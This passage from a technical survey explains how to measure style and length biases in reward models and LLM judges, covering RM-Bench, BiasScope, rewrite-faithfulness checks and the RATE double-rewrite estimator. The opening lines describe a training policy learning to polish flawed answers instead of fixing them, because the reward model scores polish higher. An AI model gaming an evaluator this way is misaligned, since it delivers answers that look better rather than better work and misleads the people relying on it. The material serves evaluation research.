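The same numbers would mislead a model in training. If it writes plain, flawed answers, polishing them raises its score by 2.0, while fixing them raises it by only 1.5. Once it has learned to polish, fixing the flaws adds only 0.5, a third as much as before.

A language model that polishes a flawed answer may also correct the flaw. Polishing with rule-based edits avoids this, as does polishing the sound answer first and then adding the same error to both the original and the polished version.

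### RM-Bench

RM-Bench applies the crossed design to 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown formatting. GPT-4o made the plain versions by removing the markdown and the concise ones by summarising. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which Liu and colleagues sort into three levels of difficulty:

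| Style of the right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| With markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In Easy comparisons the right answer has the richer style, and in Hard ones the wrong answer does. The evaluator in the worked example would succeed on Easy and Normal comparisons and fail on Hard ones. Random guessing gives 50% at every level.

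Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The model with the best average scored 46.6% on Hard comparisons, with only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Scores have since risen sharply. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models whose developers used human checks and LLM judges to select 26 million training pairs from 40 million. The best of these models scored 93.5% on Hard comparisons. Its training also included some of the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed.

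But newly trained reward models can still have the old fault. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 75,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork collection, and it reached 42.4%.

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy | Average | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 74.7 | 89.0 | 70.1 | Liu and colleagues |
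| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 69.4 | 67.6 | 57.5 | 64.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 54.8 | 78.0 | 90.3 | 74.4 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 82.6 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 92.8 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| The same, with relabelled pairs added | 93.5 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 96.0 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
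| Gemma 2 9B, earlier Skywork data | 42.4 | 70.6 | 87.6 | 66.9 | Wang and colleagues |

Better data seems to explain much, but not all, of the improvement. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but their Hard scores differ by 16 points.

A model can get a high Hard score by penalizing long answers, so that score alone doesn't prove it is a good evaluator. SOLAR did better on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones. Wang and colleagues produced a more extreme case when they reweighted their training pairs by length alone, giving less weight to pairs with a longer winning answer. Hard accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0%, while Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.3%. An evaluator that judges content should do well, and similarly well, at all three levels.

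The styles in RM-Bench differ in content as well as presentation. In the chat section, the detailed right answers average 351 tokens and their concise versions 40, so the concise versions must leave out much of the content. The detailed wrong answers in that section are also about 16% longer than the detailed right ones, so even the Normal comparisons slightly favour an evaluator that scores longer answers lower. In maths, the detailed right and wrong answers are almost identical in length.

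There is some evidence that RM-Bench scores predict how useful a reward model will be. Liu and colleagues compared four reward models with the policies trained against them and found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and performance on other tasks. With so few models, this result is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

Researchers still use RM-Bench. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives an LLM judge a set of evaluation procedures to follow, reports an average of 91.5 with a 27-billion-parameter model and 84.2 with a much larger one. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) uses the benchmark to compare ways of training reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict.

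### Finding attributes nobody thought to test

Paired rewrites test only the features that someone thought to vary. RM-Bench varies only length and markdown, so it can't show how a model treats hedging. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 92.8 on it, but was also one of the five models that Fein and colleagues found to prefer a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automate the search for biases in LLM judges. Their program starts with a list of seven known biases and uses a second language model, called the teacher, to find more:

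1. The teacher takes the wrong answer in each pair of a test set and rewrites it to appeal to a randomly chosen bias from the list, while trying to keep it wrong.
2. The judge under test chooses between the two answers and explains its choice.
3. When the judge chooses wrongly, the program asks it to explain its reasoning further, which brings out more of what may have misled it.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, names the biases that they suggest and merges those that are alike.
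5. For each new bias, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a second test set. If the judge's error rate rises at all, the bias joins the list. The cycle then repeats, up to four times.

Lai and colleagues ran this on seven small judges and found between 14 and 48 biases in each. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match a source word for word. On the second test set, JudgeBench, the rewrites raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The rise was largest in maths, at 11.1 points.

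These counts probably overstate the number of distinct biases. The list for one judge, Qwen3-8B, includes both "educational value bias" and "educational bias", as well as "elaboration bias" and "explanation bias". The standard for acceptance is also very low. "Moral licensing" joined that list because the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three answers out of 620. In later rounds, the error rate on the unedited answers was also 37.1%.

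Length may also account for part of the effect. On another test set, the rewrites raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but cutting the rewritten answers to about their original length lowered it to 27.9%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause, because answers rewritten only to be longer did no better than the originals once cut. But cutting the answers removed most of the increase, and cutting an answer can also remove whatever else made it appealing, so this check can't separate the effect of length from that of the other changes.

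The program is more convincing as a source of hard test cases. Lai and colleagues used ten biases found in a judge with only 1.5 billion parameters to make 6,200 variants of the JudgeBench pairs. They kept those that a stronger judge got wrong with the answers in either order, then had people check them, which left 1,178. On this new set, JudgeBench-Pro, the error rates of five larger judges were on average 25.9 points higher than on the original. Three of them were wrong more than half the time, and GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% to 74.7%. Biases found in a small model can therefore carry over to larger ones. The error rates are a poor guide to how often judges err in ordinary use, because the set contains only cases that a judge had already got wrong.

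Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, instead start with one pair of answers and a reward model's preference between them, then look for small edits that reverse that preference. For each of 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in the two answers. It then edits around those words to make the preferred answer worse in that respect or the rejected answer better. The paper calls an edit that reverses the preference a counterfactual and one that does not a semifactual. The share of pairs that an attribute's edits reverse shows how sensitive the reward model is to that attribute.

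Directing the edits in this way worked much better than asking for random ones. On a set of questions about harmful requests, Jiang and colleagues found reversing edits for both answers in 69% of pairs, compared with 22% for random rewrites by GPT-4o. On a set of much longer answers, the figures were 33% and 4%.

The method can show that two reward models agree for different reasons. In one example, both preferred an answer that declined to give out private information about a phone number. Five edits to the manner or informativeness of that answer reversed the older model's preference. Only two edits, to sensitivity and informativeness, reversed the newer model's preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the newer model was responding to the privacy risk.

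Some of the most useful findings come from edits that don't reverse the model's preference. When someone asked about betting on dog fights, the newer model rightly preferred an answer that avoided the question. Making this answer disrespectful to the user should have lowered its score but raised it instead. Because the preference stayed the same, the method counts the edit as a semifactual, along with edits that barely changed the score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their categories hide this difference, which shows up only in the scores.

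A reversal also depends on how close the two answers' scores were before the edit. An edit that lowers a score by 1.0 will reverse a lead of 0.5 but not one of 1.5. Reversal rates are therefore a poor measure of effect size, and comparing them between reward models or datasets can mislead if the typical leads differ.

Both methods are best used to suggest attributes to test properly. Jiang and colleagues still rely on a list that people drew up with help from language models, although the direction of an effect can be unexpected. BiasScope can add to its own list, but it measures the average effect of its biases on the same pairs it used to select them, which exaggerates the effect. Once either method finds a candidate, the tester should write a precise instruction for it and make new pairs from answers not used in the search.

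## Checking that a rewrite changed only what it should

Suppose a language model makes 300 answers more formal, and the evaluator scores the new versions lower. Formality may be the cause, but the model may also have dropped a caveat from some answers, shortened others, and left a few as informal as before. The tester has to check whether each rewrite changed the target attribute, preserved the content, and left everything else the same.

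A check needs to measure separately whether the rewrite changed what it should and whether it left everything else the same. A model that returned every answer unchanged would preserve the content perfectly, but the test couldn't show whether presentation affects the score. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which edits texts to reverse the opinion of one aspect, reports how often the target opinion changed, how often all the other opinions stayed the same, and how much of the wording changed. Most of its quality figures cover only the edits that passed a filter, so it also reports the share that passed, since a high fidelity score might only mean that the filter had removed the difficult texts.

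### A standard written by people

The clearest model for such checks is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which predates the use of language models for the rewriting. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews as if one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambiance or noise) had been different, which brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled the sentiment of each text towards every aspect. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The label for food changes from positive to negative, and the labels for ambiance and service stay the same.

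These labels show whether the target attribute changed and whether three others stayed the same. They don't show whether the edited review is also shorter or tidier, because nobody labelled length or tidiness. CEBaB's edits change content, but its design works for presentation too. Testers can list the attributes that an edit might change, then have people label each one before and after the edit.

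### How faithful language-model rewrites are

Few studies have measured whether rewrites made to test reward models change only what they should. Reber and colleagues read samples of their rewrites, but concede that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective because there is no ground truth.

The closest measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern other kinds of text. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to restyle research ideas. *PersonaFactory* (2026) restyles users' messages to fit invented personas. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used a model to make scientific claims more cautious or more persuasive, or to add one word to them. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) used Gemma 4 31B to reword short passages around one planted error. Reviewers then compared samples of the rewrites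 with the originals.

| Source | Question for the reviewers | Rewrites that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Is the scientific substance the same? | 92.5% of 240 |
| *PersonaFactory* | Is the core request the same? | 92 of 100 |
| Wu, Ho and colleagues | Is the meaning consistent with the original? | 81.8% of 282 |
| Kaliutau | Apart from the planted error, is all the asserted information the same? | 4 of 24 |

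Much of the spread probably comes from how strict the question was. In *PersonaFactory*, a strict model judge found added content in 25 of the 100 messages. The annotators confirmed most of those additions but thought 23 of the 25 messages still kept the core request. A paired test needs the stricter standard, because an added sentence can change an evaluator's score even when the main point is intact. Heavy rewording often fails that standard. Kaliutau instructed the model to keep every proposition and qualification, but one rewrite still turned a tentative inference about halos and filaments into a definite one.

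Rewrites in stronger styles seem to lose more of the original content. Ji and colleagues' annotators found the substance intact in 97.5% of plain paraphrases, 90% of versions with a grand narrative, and 87.5% of versions that combined several kinds of hype. With 40 pairs per style, the highest and lowest figures differ by only four pairs. But *PersonaFactory* found a similar pattern. Each time the rewriter got more information about a persona's style, the text matched the style better and moved further from the original.

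A small edit can still change a text's meaning. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) rates an edit as more minimal when it keeps more of the original text, but cautions that a high score does not prove that no smaller edit would work. One of Kaliutau's planted errors replaces a single word, changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, that edit turns a correct claim into a false one.

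### What a small error rate costs

Let $\delta$ be the true effect of a style on the score, $p$ the share of rewrites that lose a claim, and $d$ the number of points that the evaluator deducts for the loss. Then

$$\text{measured shift} = \delta - p\,d.$$

If 5% of "style-only" rewrites lose a claim and the evaluator deducts 4 points from each of them, the mean score falls by $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$. This would hide a real style bonus of 0.2, or make an evaluator that ignored the style seem to penalise it by 0.2. At the 12.5% rate that Ji and colleagues found for hype, the same deduction would shift the mean by 0.5.

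Collecting more pairs does not reduce the error from rewrites that changed more than they should; it only shrinks the margin of error around the biased result. But only a few pairs have this problem, so it moves the mean score change much more than the median. A gap between the mean and median is a good reason to read the pairs whose scores changed most.

### Checks in order of cost

The easiest check to run is a program that applies fixed rules. Shin and Sala accept a language model's rewrite only if it keeps every number and the same count of negations, adds no web address, and stays within set limits on length and vocabulary shared with the original. For code, running the same tests before and after the edit is a similar check. Fixed rules can also quickly show that a model is unsuitable for rewriting. On a collection of research papers, Llama-3.1-8B's rewrites failed the number check,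 so Shin and Sala used only mechanical edits there.

Shin and Sala also print a rewrite that passed their rules. In the original restaurant review, the writer likes the place "a lot better" since it moved and loves the patio. In the concise version, the writer likes it "more" and the patio is nice. No number or negation changed, but the evaluators had to predict the reviewer's star rating, so the reviewer's enthusiasm was part of the content to preserve. Shin and Sala acknowledge that their rules do not guarantee preservation. The change from "roughly" to "exactly" would also pass.

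The next check compares embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. For lists $u$ and $v$, the usual measure is the cosine,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.7 after back-translation, a speech round trip or the deletion of one word. If a version fell short, they tried again, and after ten failures they left the text out. This removes garbled output, but it is a weak guard against small errors, because one list of numbers has to summarise the whole text. Deleting "not" from a long answer can reverse a claim and barely move the cosine.

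*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) compares documents more exactly, using a separate program for each of 52 document types to extract the parts that matter, such as the ingredients, quantities and steps of a recipe. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g then lowers the similarity score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. A rule that compared digits would flag both changes. General-purpose similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, captured at most 25% of the variation in these scores. Most answers to open questions have no such fixed structure to extract.

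Entailment models come closer to comparing claims, because they predict whether one text follows from another. The check has to run in both directions. If the rewrite doesn't follow from the original, it has added or strengthened something, and if the original doesn't follow from the rewrite, the rewrite has left something out. Only the first direction catches a change from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", because the exact figure implies the rough one. Shared wording can mislead entailment models, and a light rewrite shares most of its wording with the original. Testing each claim in an answer separately makes one changed claim easier to detect among twenty unchanged ones.

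### A second language model as checker

A language model can make the whole comparison, but its verdict depends heavily on how much else has changed. Kaliutau took 80 passages and changed how strongly each made one claim, for instance from "some streams" to "all streams". Four models then judged whether the meaning had survived. In one condition, the planted change was the only edit. In another, Gemma had reworded the rest of the passage and kept the altered sentence word for word. In the last, the judges saw the same reworded passages along with an instruction to check every claim, qualification, negation and frequency. Every approval was a mistake:

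| Judge | Planted change alone | Reworded passage | Reworded passage, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with a verdict in both conditions, rewording raised the rate of false approval by 23 to 60 percentage points. Most of the reworded passages in the reviewed sample contained changes besides the planted one, so the judges approved more often when they had more reason to object. Sometimes they noticed the planted change and approved the passage anyway. For example, DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" when it was the only change, but approved it in a reworded passage, calling it "minor".

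The checklist takes almost no extra effort and clearly helps, but how often it rejects good rewrites is unknown. The only harmless edit in the experiment was an added heading, which is much easier to approve than a good paraphrase. *PersonaFactory* suggests that a strict judge does reject too much. In eight of the nine cases where both annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge was stricter. For a filter, rejecting some good rewrites is better than accepting bad ones, provided enough rewrites remain.

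### Human annotators

Human checks are the most expensive, and the checkers can disagree. When four researchers checked the scientific claims that Wu, Ho and colleagues had rewritten, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25. Kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, because annotators would then often agree by chance. Two who each answered "consistent" at random 82% of the time would agree on about 70% of claims. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this, was 0.71. Wu, Ho and colleagues conclude that the annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. Human checks like these are better for estimating an error rate than for deciding which pairs to discard.

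Annotators sometimes disagree about what counts as a change. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), annotators judged whether each of 92 edits affected the paper's soundness, was plausible and was minimal. They disagreed most often about edits to conclusions (40%) and findings (33%). One difficulty was the word "significant", which may or may not be a statistical claim.

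The number of rewrites checked also matters. One author inspected ten edits of each type that was supposed to preserve a paper's meaning, and found no errors. After ten checks with no errors, the true error rate for a type could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It takes 59 such checks to bring that limit below 5%.

### When the models are related

A check is weaker when the rewriter, the checker and the evaluator come from one model family, because models with similar training may make similar mistakes. If the rewriter and the checker both treat "roughly" as filler, the rewriter will drop it and the checker will approve the change. If the rewriter is related to the evaluator, the evaluator may favour the rewriter's style, which would raise the score of every rewrite regardless of the instruction. If the checker is related to the evaluator, it may discard the pairs whose two versions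 the evaluator would have scored differently, which makes the evaluator look more stable than it is.

In Kaliutau's results, Gemma's high approval rate for passages it had reworded itself looks more like general leniency than bias toward its own prose. It approved more of these passages than any other judge, but it was also the most lenient when the planted changes appeared without rewording. Rewording raised its false approvals by 35 points, almost the same as Qwen's 34 and well below DeepSeek's 60.

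It is sensible to check rewrites with a model unrelated to the one that wrote them, but this does not make the verdicts reliable. In *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro audited 40 reasoning traces that another model had rewritten in classical Chinese. It passed 27 and reported minor issues in 11 and major issues in two, but it also marked none of the 40 as containing a major error.

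Repeating the test with a second rewriter is more informative. Wu, Ho and colleagues did this with a model that judges whether a table or figure supports a claim. Making true claims more cautious raised the estimated probability of a "supported" verdict by 0.054 with one rewriter and 0.056 with the other, so the caution probably caused the increase. Making false claims more persuasive lowered the probability by 0.021 with the first rewriter and only 0.003 with the second. The margins of error overlap, but a difference this large may mean that the first rewriter's habits caused the drop.

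### The round-trip check

The evaluator itself can help detect unwanted changes. Reber and colleagues took replies from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant, and had GPT-4o reverse their sentiment and then reverse it back. If nothing but sentiment had changed, the twice-rewritten replies should have had the same distribution of scores as the originals, but the distributions differed under the reward model ArmoRM. They plot the shift and attribute it to off-target changes.

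They also report scores for ten sampled replies. The average fell from 0.091 to 0.085 after the round trip, with six scores falling and four rising. Individual scores typically moved about 0.011 up or down, almost twice the change in the average. Ten replies are too few to estimate the average shift, but they show why it is better to compare each reply with its own later version than to compare only the two distributions.

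One reply had asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". GPT-4o answered the question instead of rewriting it, a failure that the check exposes. The score went from 0.077 to 0.108, then to 0.094 after the second rewrite. Another reply called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup but was wrongly labelled as negative in sentiment. The second rewrite therefore called the soup disappointing, and the score fell from 0.100 to 0.051. This one reply accounts for most of the fall in the average.

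The round-trip check misses any unintended change that the second rewrite reverses. In one example, a reply listing what a criminal justice degree can do became a list of what it cannot do, and then a list of what it prepares people for. The score went from 0.107 to 0.039 and back to 0.109, so the round trip looks almost perfect, even though the first rewrite changed the facts as well as the sentiment. A rewriter that ignored both instructions would also pass the check.

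A better rewriter can make far fewer unintended changes. Laban and colleagues had 19 models edit documents of a few thousand tokens and then reverse the edit, for example by splitting a ledger by category and merging it again. After one such round trip, GPT-4o's documents scored 45.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, while those of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8. Restyling a short answer is much easier, so the gap between rewriters should be smaller there.

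### Noise and placebo controls

Even a perfect rewrite can get a different score if the evaluator is noisy. To measure the noise, run the evaluator twice on the same text. Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 200 pairs, the average difference then has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\times 0.5}{\sqrt{200}} = 0.05,$$

so a style effect of 0.2 would stand out. The result is very different if the tester ignores the sign of each difference. For normally distributed noise, the average absolute difference between two scores of an identical text would be about 0.56, however many pairs there were. Anyone who reports absolute differences has to compare them with this figure instead of with zero.

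A placebo rewrite measures how much the score changes just from passing a text through the rewriter. The instruction might be "Rewrite this answer without changing its meaning, length, layout or tone." If scores rise by 0.15 after the placebo and by 0.25 after a rewrite for formality, formality accounts for about 0.10 of the second rise. Telling the rewriter to change nothing is a weaker control, because it may copy the text without making its usual alterations.

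Ji and colleagues include both controls, an untouched copy and a plain paraphrase. Their index of style bias takes the shift from a neutral version to the styled one, subtracts the shift from the neutral version to the paraphrase, and averages the absolute values:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|(J_{\text{style}}-J_{\text{neutral}})-(J_{\text{para}}-J_{\text{neutral}})\big| = \mathbb{E}\,\big|J_{\text{style}}-J_{\text{para}}\big|,$$

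where $J$ is the judge's score. The neutral score cancels, so the index compares the styled version directly with the paraphrase. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting likewise compares two texts that have both been through the rewriter. Because Ji and colleagues' index uses absolute values, noise alone keeps it above zero.

Subtracting a placebo's effect removes only the errors that it shares with the real rewrite. Ji and colleagues' annotators found altered substance in 2.5% of the paraphrases and 12.5% of the hyped versions. If a judge deducted 4 points for each altered text, the subtraction would still leave an average error of 0.4 points, twice the style effect in the earlier example.

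## Estimating the effect when rewrites are imperfect

Double rewriting corrects each pair for changes that the rewriter makes regardless of its instructions, because those changes appear in both of the texts compared. Reber and colleagues use it in RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), which estimates how much an attribute adds to the score on average.

### What there is to estimate

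Let $W$ be 1 for answers that have the attribute and 0 for those that lack it. Every answer has a version with the attribute, $y(1)$, and a version without it, $y(0)$, which are the same in all other respects. One of them is the answer itself, and the other is its counterfactual. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average gap between their scores:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0))\big].$$

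The term comes from medicine, where the treatment might be a drug. Here the treatment is the attribute. The same average can be taken over only the answers that already have the attribute, or over only those that lack it:

$$\text{ATT} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0)) \mid W=1\big], \qquad \text{ATU} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y(1)) - r(x,y(0)) \mid W=0\big].$$

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated, and ATU for the effect on the untreated. Suppose 100 answers contain lists and 300 do not. Removing the lists from the 100 lowers their scores by 0.2 on average, and adding lists to the 300 raises theirs by 0.6. The ATT is 0.2, the ATU is 0.6, and the ATE is

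$$\tfrac{100}{400}\times 0.2 + \tfrac{300}{400}\times 0.6 = 0.5.$$

A gap like this could arise if most of the answers with lists were recipes, and the evaluator scored recipes well in any format.

Reber and colleagues let the tester choose among these quantities. A developer who worries that a policy will learn to add lists needs the ATU, measured on the kind of answers the policy writes now. Someone who plans to remove lists from finished answers needs the ATT. The ATE depends on how many answers in the collection have the attribute, so two testers with the same evaluator but different collections can get different values. Reporting all three is safest.

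### Three estimators

The naive estimator uses no rewrites. It subtracts the average score of the $n_0$ answers without the attribute from the average score of the $n_1$ answers with it:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i,y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i,y_i).$$

This mixes the attribute's effect with that of every other difference between the two groups, however many answers there are.

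The single-rewrite estimator compares each answer with its own rewrite. Let $r_i$ be the score of answer $i$, $r_i'$ the score of its rewrite to the opposite attribute value, and $r_i''$ the score once the rewriter has changed that text back. The difference for answer $i$ is

$$\tilde\delta_i = \begin{cases} r_i - r_i' & \text{when } w_i=1,\\ r_i' - r_i & \text{when } w_i=0.\end{cases}$$

The double-rewrite estimator replaces the original answer with the rewrite of the rewrite:

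$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} r_i'' - r_i' & \text{when } w_i=1,\\ r_i' - r_i'' & \text{when } w_i=0.\end{cases}$$

Both formulas subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.

Reber and colleagues show the difference on film reviews. The attribute is whether a review starts with a vowel, which should have almost no effect on its score. They misspelled 30% of the words in the reviews that start with a vowel and left the others alone. Here are the scores for one review of each kind:

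| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewritten back | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, clean | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Average | | | | −1.0 | −0.05 |

The misspelled review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the opening "It", as instructed, but also corrected the spelling. The score rose by 2.0, and the single-rewrite estimator attributes the whole increase to the first letter. When GPT-4o put the "It" back, the spelling stayed correct and the score did not change. The naive estimator does worst on these two reviews, giving an estimate of $-7.6-(-5.2)=-2.4$.

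The clean review also has an off-target change. The original says "My girlfriend", the first rewrite says "An ex-girlfriend", and the second says "My ex-girlfriend", so the double rewrite compares two texts that both say "ex".

### RATE step by step

1. Label each answer as having the attribute or lacking it. Leave out answers for which the attribute makes no sense. GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then restore it, and the question came back asking whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".
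2. Write an instruction for each direction and refine both on a sample. For length, Reber and colleagues asked for a longer or shorter answer and told the model to change nothing else. They added that it should rewrite questions and not answer them.
3. Rewrite every answer to the opposite value of the attribute.
4. Rewrite each result back to the original value. The rewriter should not see the original answer at this point, since it could simply copy it.
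5. Score both rewritten texts. The original's score does not enter the estimate, but it is worth keeping for the round-trip check.
6. For each answer, subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it, whichever came first.
7. Average these differences over the answers that started with the attribute to get the ATT, and over those that started without it to get the ATU. The ATE weights the two averages by $n_1/(n_0+n_1)$ and $n_0/(n_0+n_1)$.

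An attribute that comes in degrees, such as length, first has to be split into two values, such as shorter and longer. The estimate then depends on how much the two versions differ in length, so it is useful to report the average word count of each.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide everything about an answer into three parts. $W$ is the target attribute. $Z$ is whatever the rewriter never changes, such as the topic. The third part, $\xi$, is whatever it might change by accident, such as spelling or layout. Their proof rests on two assumptions:

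- **Off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite.** After any rewrite, $\xi$ is a random draw from one distribution, which is the same whether the rewriter was adding the attribute or removing it.
- **Off-target features add to the score without interacting with the rest.** The score splits into two terms, $r = r_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + r_\xi(x,\xi)$.

Take an answer that has the attribute. Its rewrite has $W=0$ and some off-target features $\xi'$. The rewrite of the rewrite has $W=1$ and off-target features $\xi''$. The difference between their scores is

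$$\delta = \big[r_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) + r_\xi(x,\xi'')\big] - \big[r_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + r_\xi(x,\xi')\big].$$

By the first assumption, $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ come from the same distribution, so the two $r_\xi$ terms have the same expected value and cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = r_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - r_{W,Z}(x,0,Z).$$

By the second assumption, this is also the attribute's effect in the original answer, because the original's typos and layout would add the same amount to the scores of both its versions. By Theorem 4.1 in the paper, the estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased and their errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as long as scores are bounded and the answers are independent draws from one population. The cancellation happens only on average, so the estimate from a single pair can still be far off.

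The same algebra shows when a single rewrite is good enough. For an answer that has the attribute and whose own off-target features are $v$, the single rewrite leaves an error of

$$r_\xi(x,v) - \mathbb{E}[r_\xi(x,\xi')],$$

which is the cost of whatever the rewriter tidied up. For an answer without the attribute, the error has the opposite sign. If the two groups are equally large and equally untidy, the errors cancel in the ATE, although the ATT and ATU are still wrong. The misspelled reviews defeat the single rewrite because only one group has typos.

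### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that their two assumptions are sufficient for imperfect rewrites to give a correct estimate, but either assumption can fail in an ordinary test.

Suppose that rewriting an answer to be helpful adds 40 words, rewriting it to be unhelpful removes them, and the evaluator gives 0.01 points per word. Whichever version came first, the helpful one is 40 words longer, so every difference contains an extra

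$$40 \times 0.01 = 0.4.$$

RATE's estimate is 0.4 too high, and an estimate from a single rewrite would be too high by the same amount. The error is easy to find by comparing the lengths of the two rewritten texts and any other features a program can measure. If the instruction made added information part of being helpful, some of the extra words belong to the attribute and are not an error.

The second assumption fails when the attribute's value depends on something that the rewriter changes. Suppose an evaluator gives these scores:

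| | With the attribute | Without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 10.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Text with typos | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

If every answer in the collection has typos, the right estimate is 0.5, but every rewrite removes the typos. An answer that has the attribute scores 7.0, then 8.0 when a rewrite removes the attribute, and 10.0 when a second rewrite restores it. An answer that lacks the attribute scores 6.5, then 10.0 when a rewrite adds it, and 8.0 when a second rewrite removes it. RATE compares the two rewrites and gets 2.0 in both cases. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −1.0 and 3.5. If the groups are the same size, these average 1.25, which is also wrong but closer to 0.5 than RATE's estimate.

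The figure of 2.0 describes how the evaluator treats the attribute in clean text. A tester may want this figure if the evaluator will score the output of a language model, which seldom misspells anything, but it would be the wrong figure for an evaluator that grades students' essays. In that case, a program can add the same typos to both rewritten texts before the evaluator scores them, which here gives $7.0-6.5=0.5$.

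Changes can also build up over repeated rewrites. Suppose each rewrite corrects half of the typos it finds, and each typo lowers the score by 0.1 points. An answer with eight typos has four after one rewrite and two after the next, so the second rewrite adds 0.2 points through spelling alone. This makes the ATT 0.2 too high and the ATU 0.2 too low. The errors cancel in the ATE when the groups are of equal size, so a surprising gap between the ATT and the ATU is a reason to look for drift.

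A more serious problem arises when the first rewrite removes something that the second can't restore. Several of the randomly chosen helpfulness examples that Reber and colleagues print have this fault. In one, a helpful reply summarised the treatment options for anxiety and scored 0.164 with the reward model ArmoRM. The unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking", scored 0.047. GPT-4o, which no longer had the original information, was asked to make this helpful again and wrote a request for more details, which scored 0.040. The estimated effect of helpfulness in this example is 0.117 points with the single rewrite and −0.007 with the double rewrite.

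Seven of the printed replies started out helpful. Making them unhelpful lowered their scores by 0.038 on average, and making them helpful again recovered none of that loss. RATE relies on the second rewrite restoring the attribute. If helpfulness consists largely of information, a rewriter that has deleted the information cannot restore it, and the estimated ATT will be too low. This problem affects the ATU less, because its first rewrite adds helpfulness and its second removes it.

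### What the experiments found

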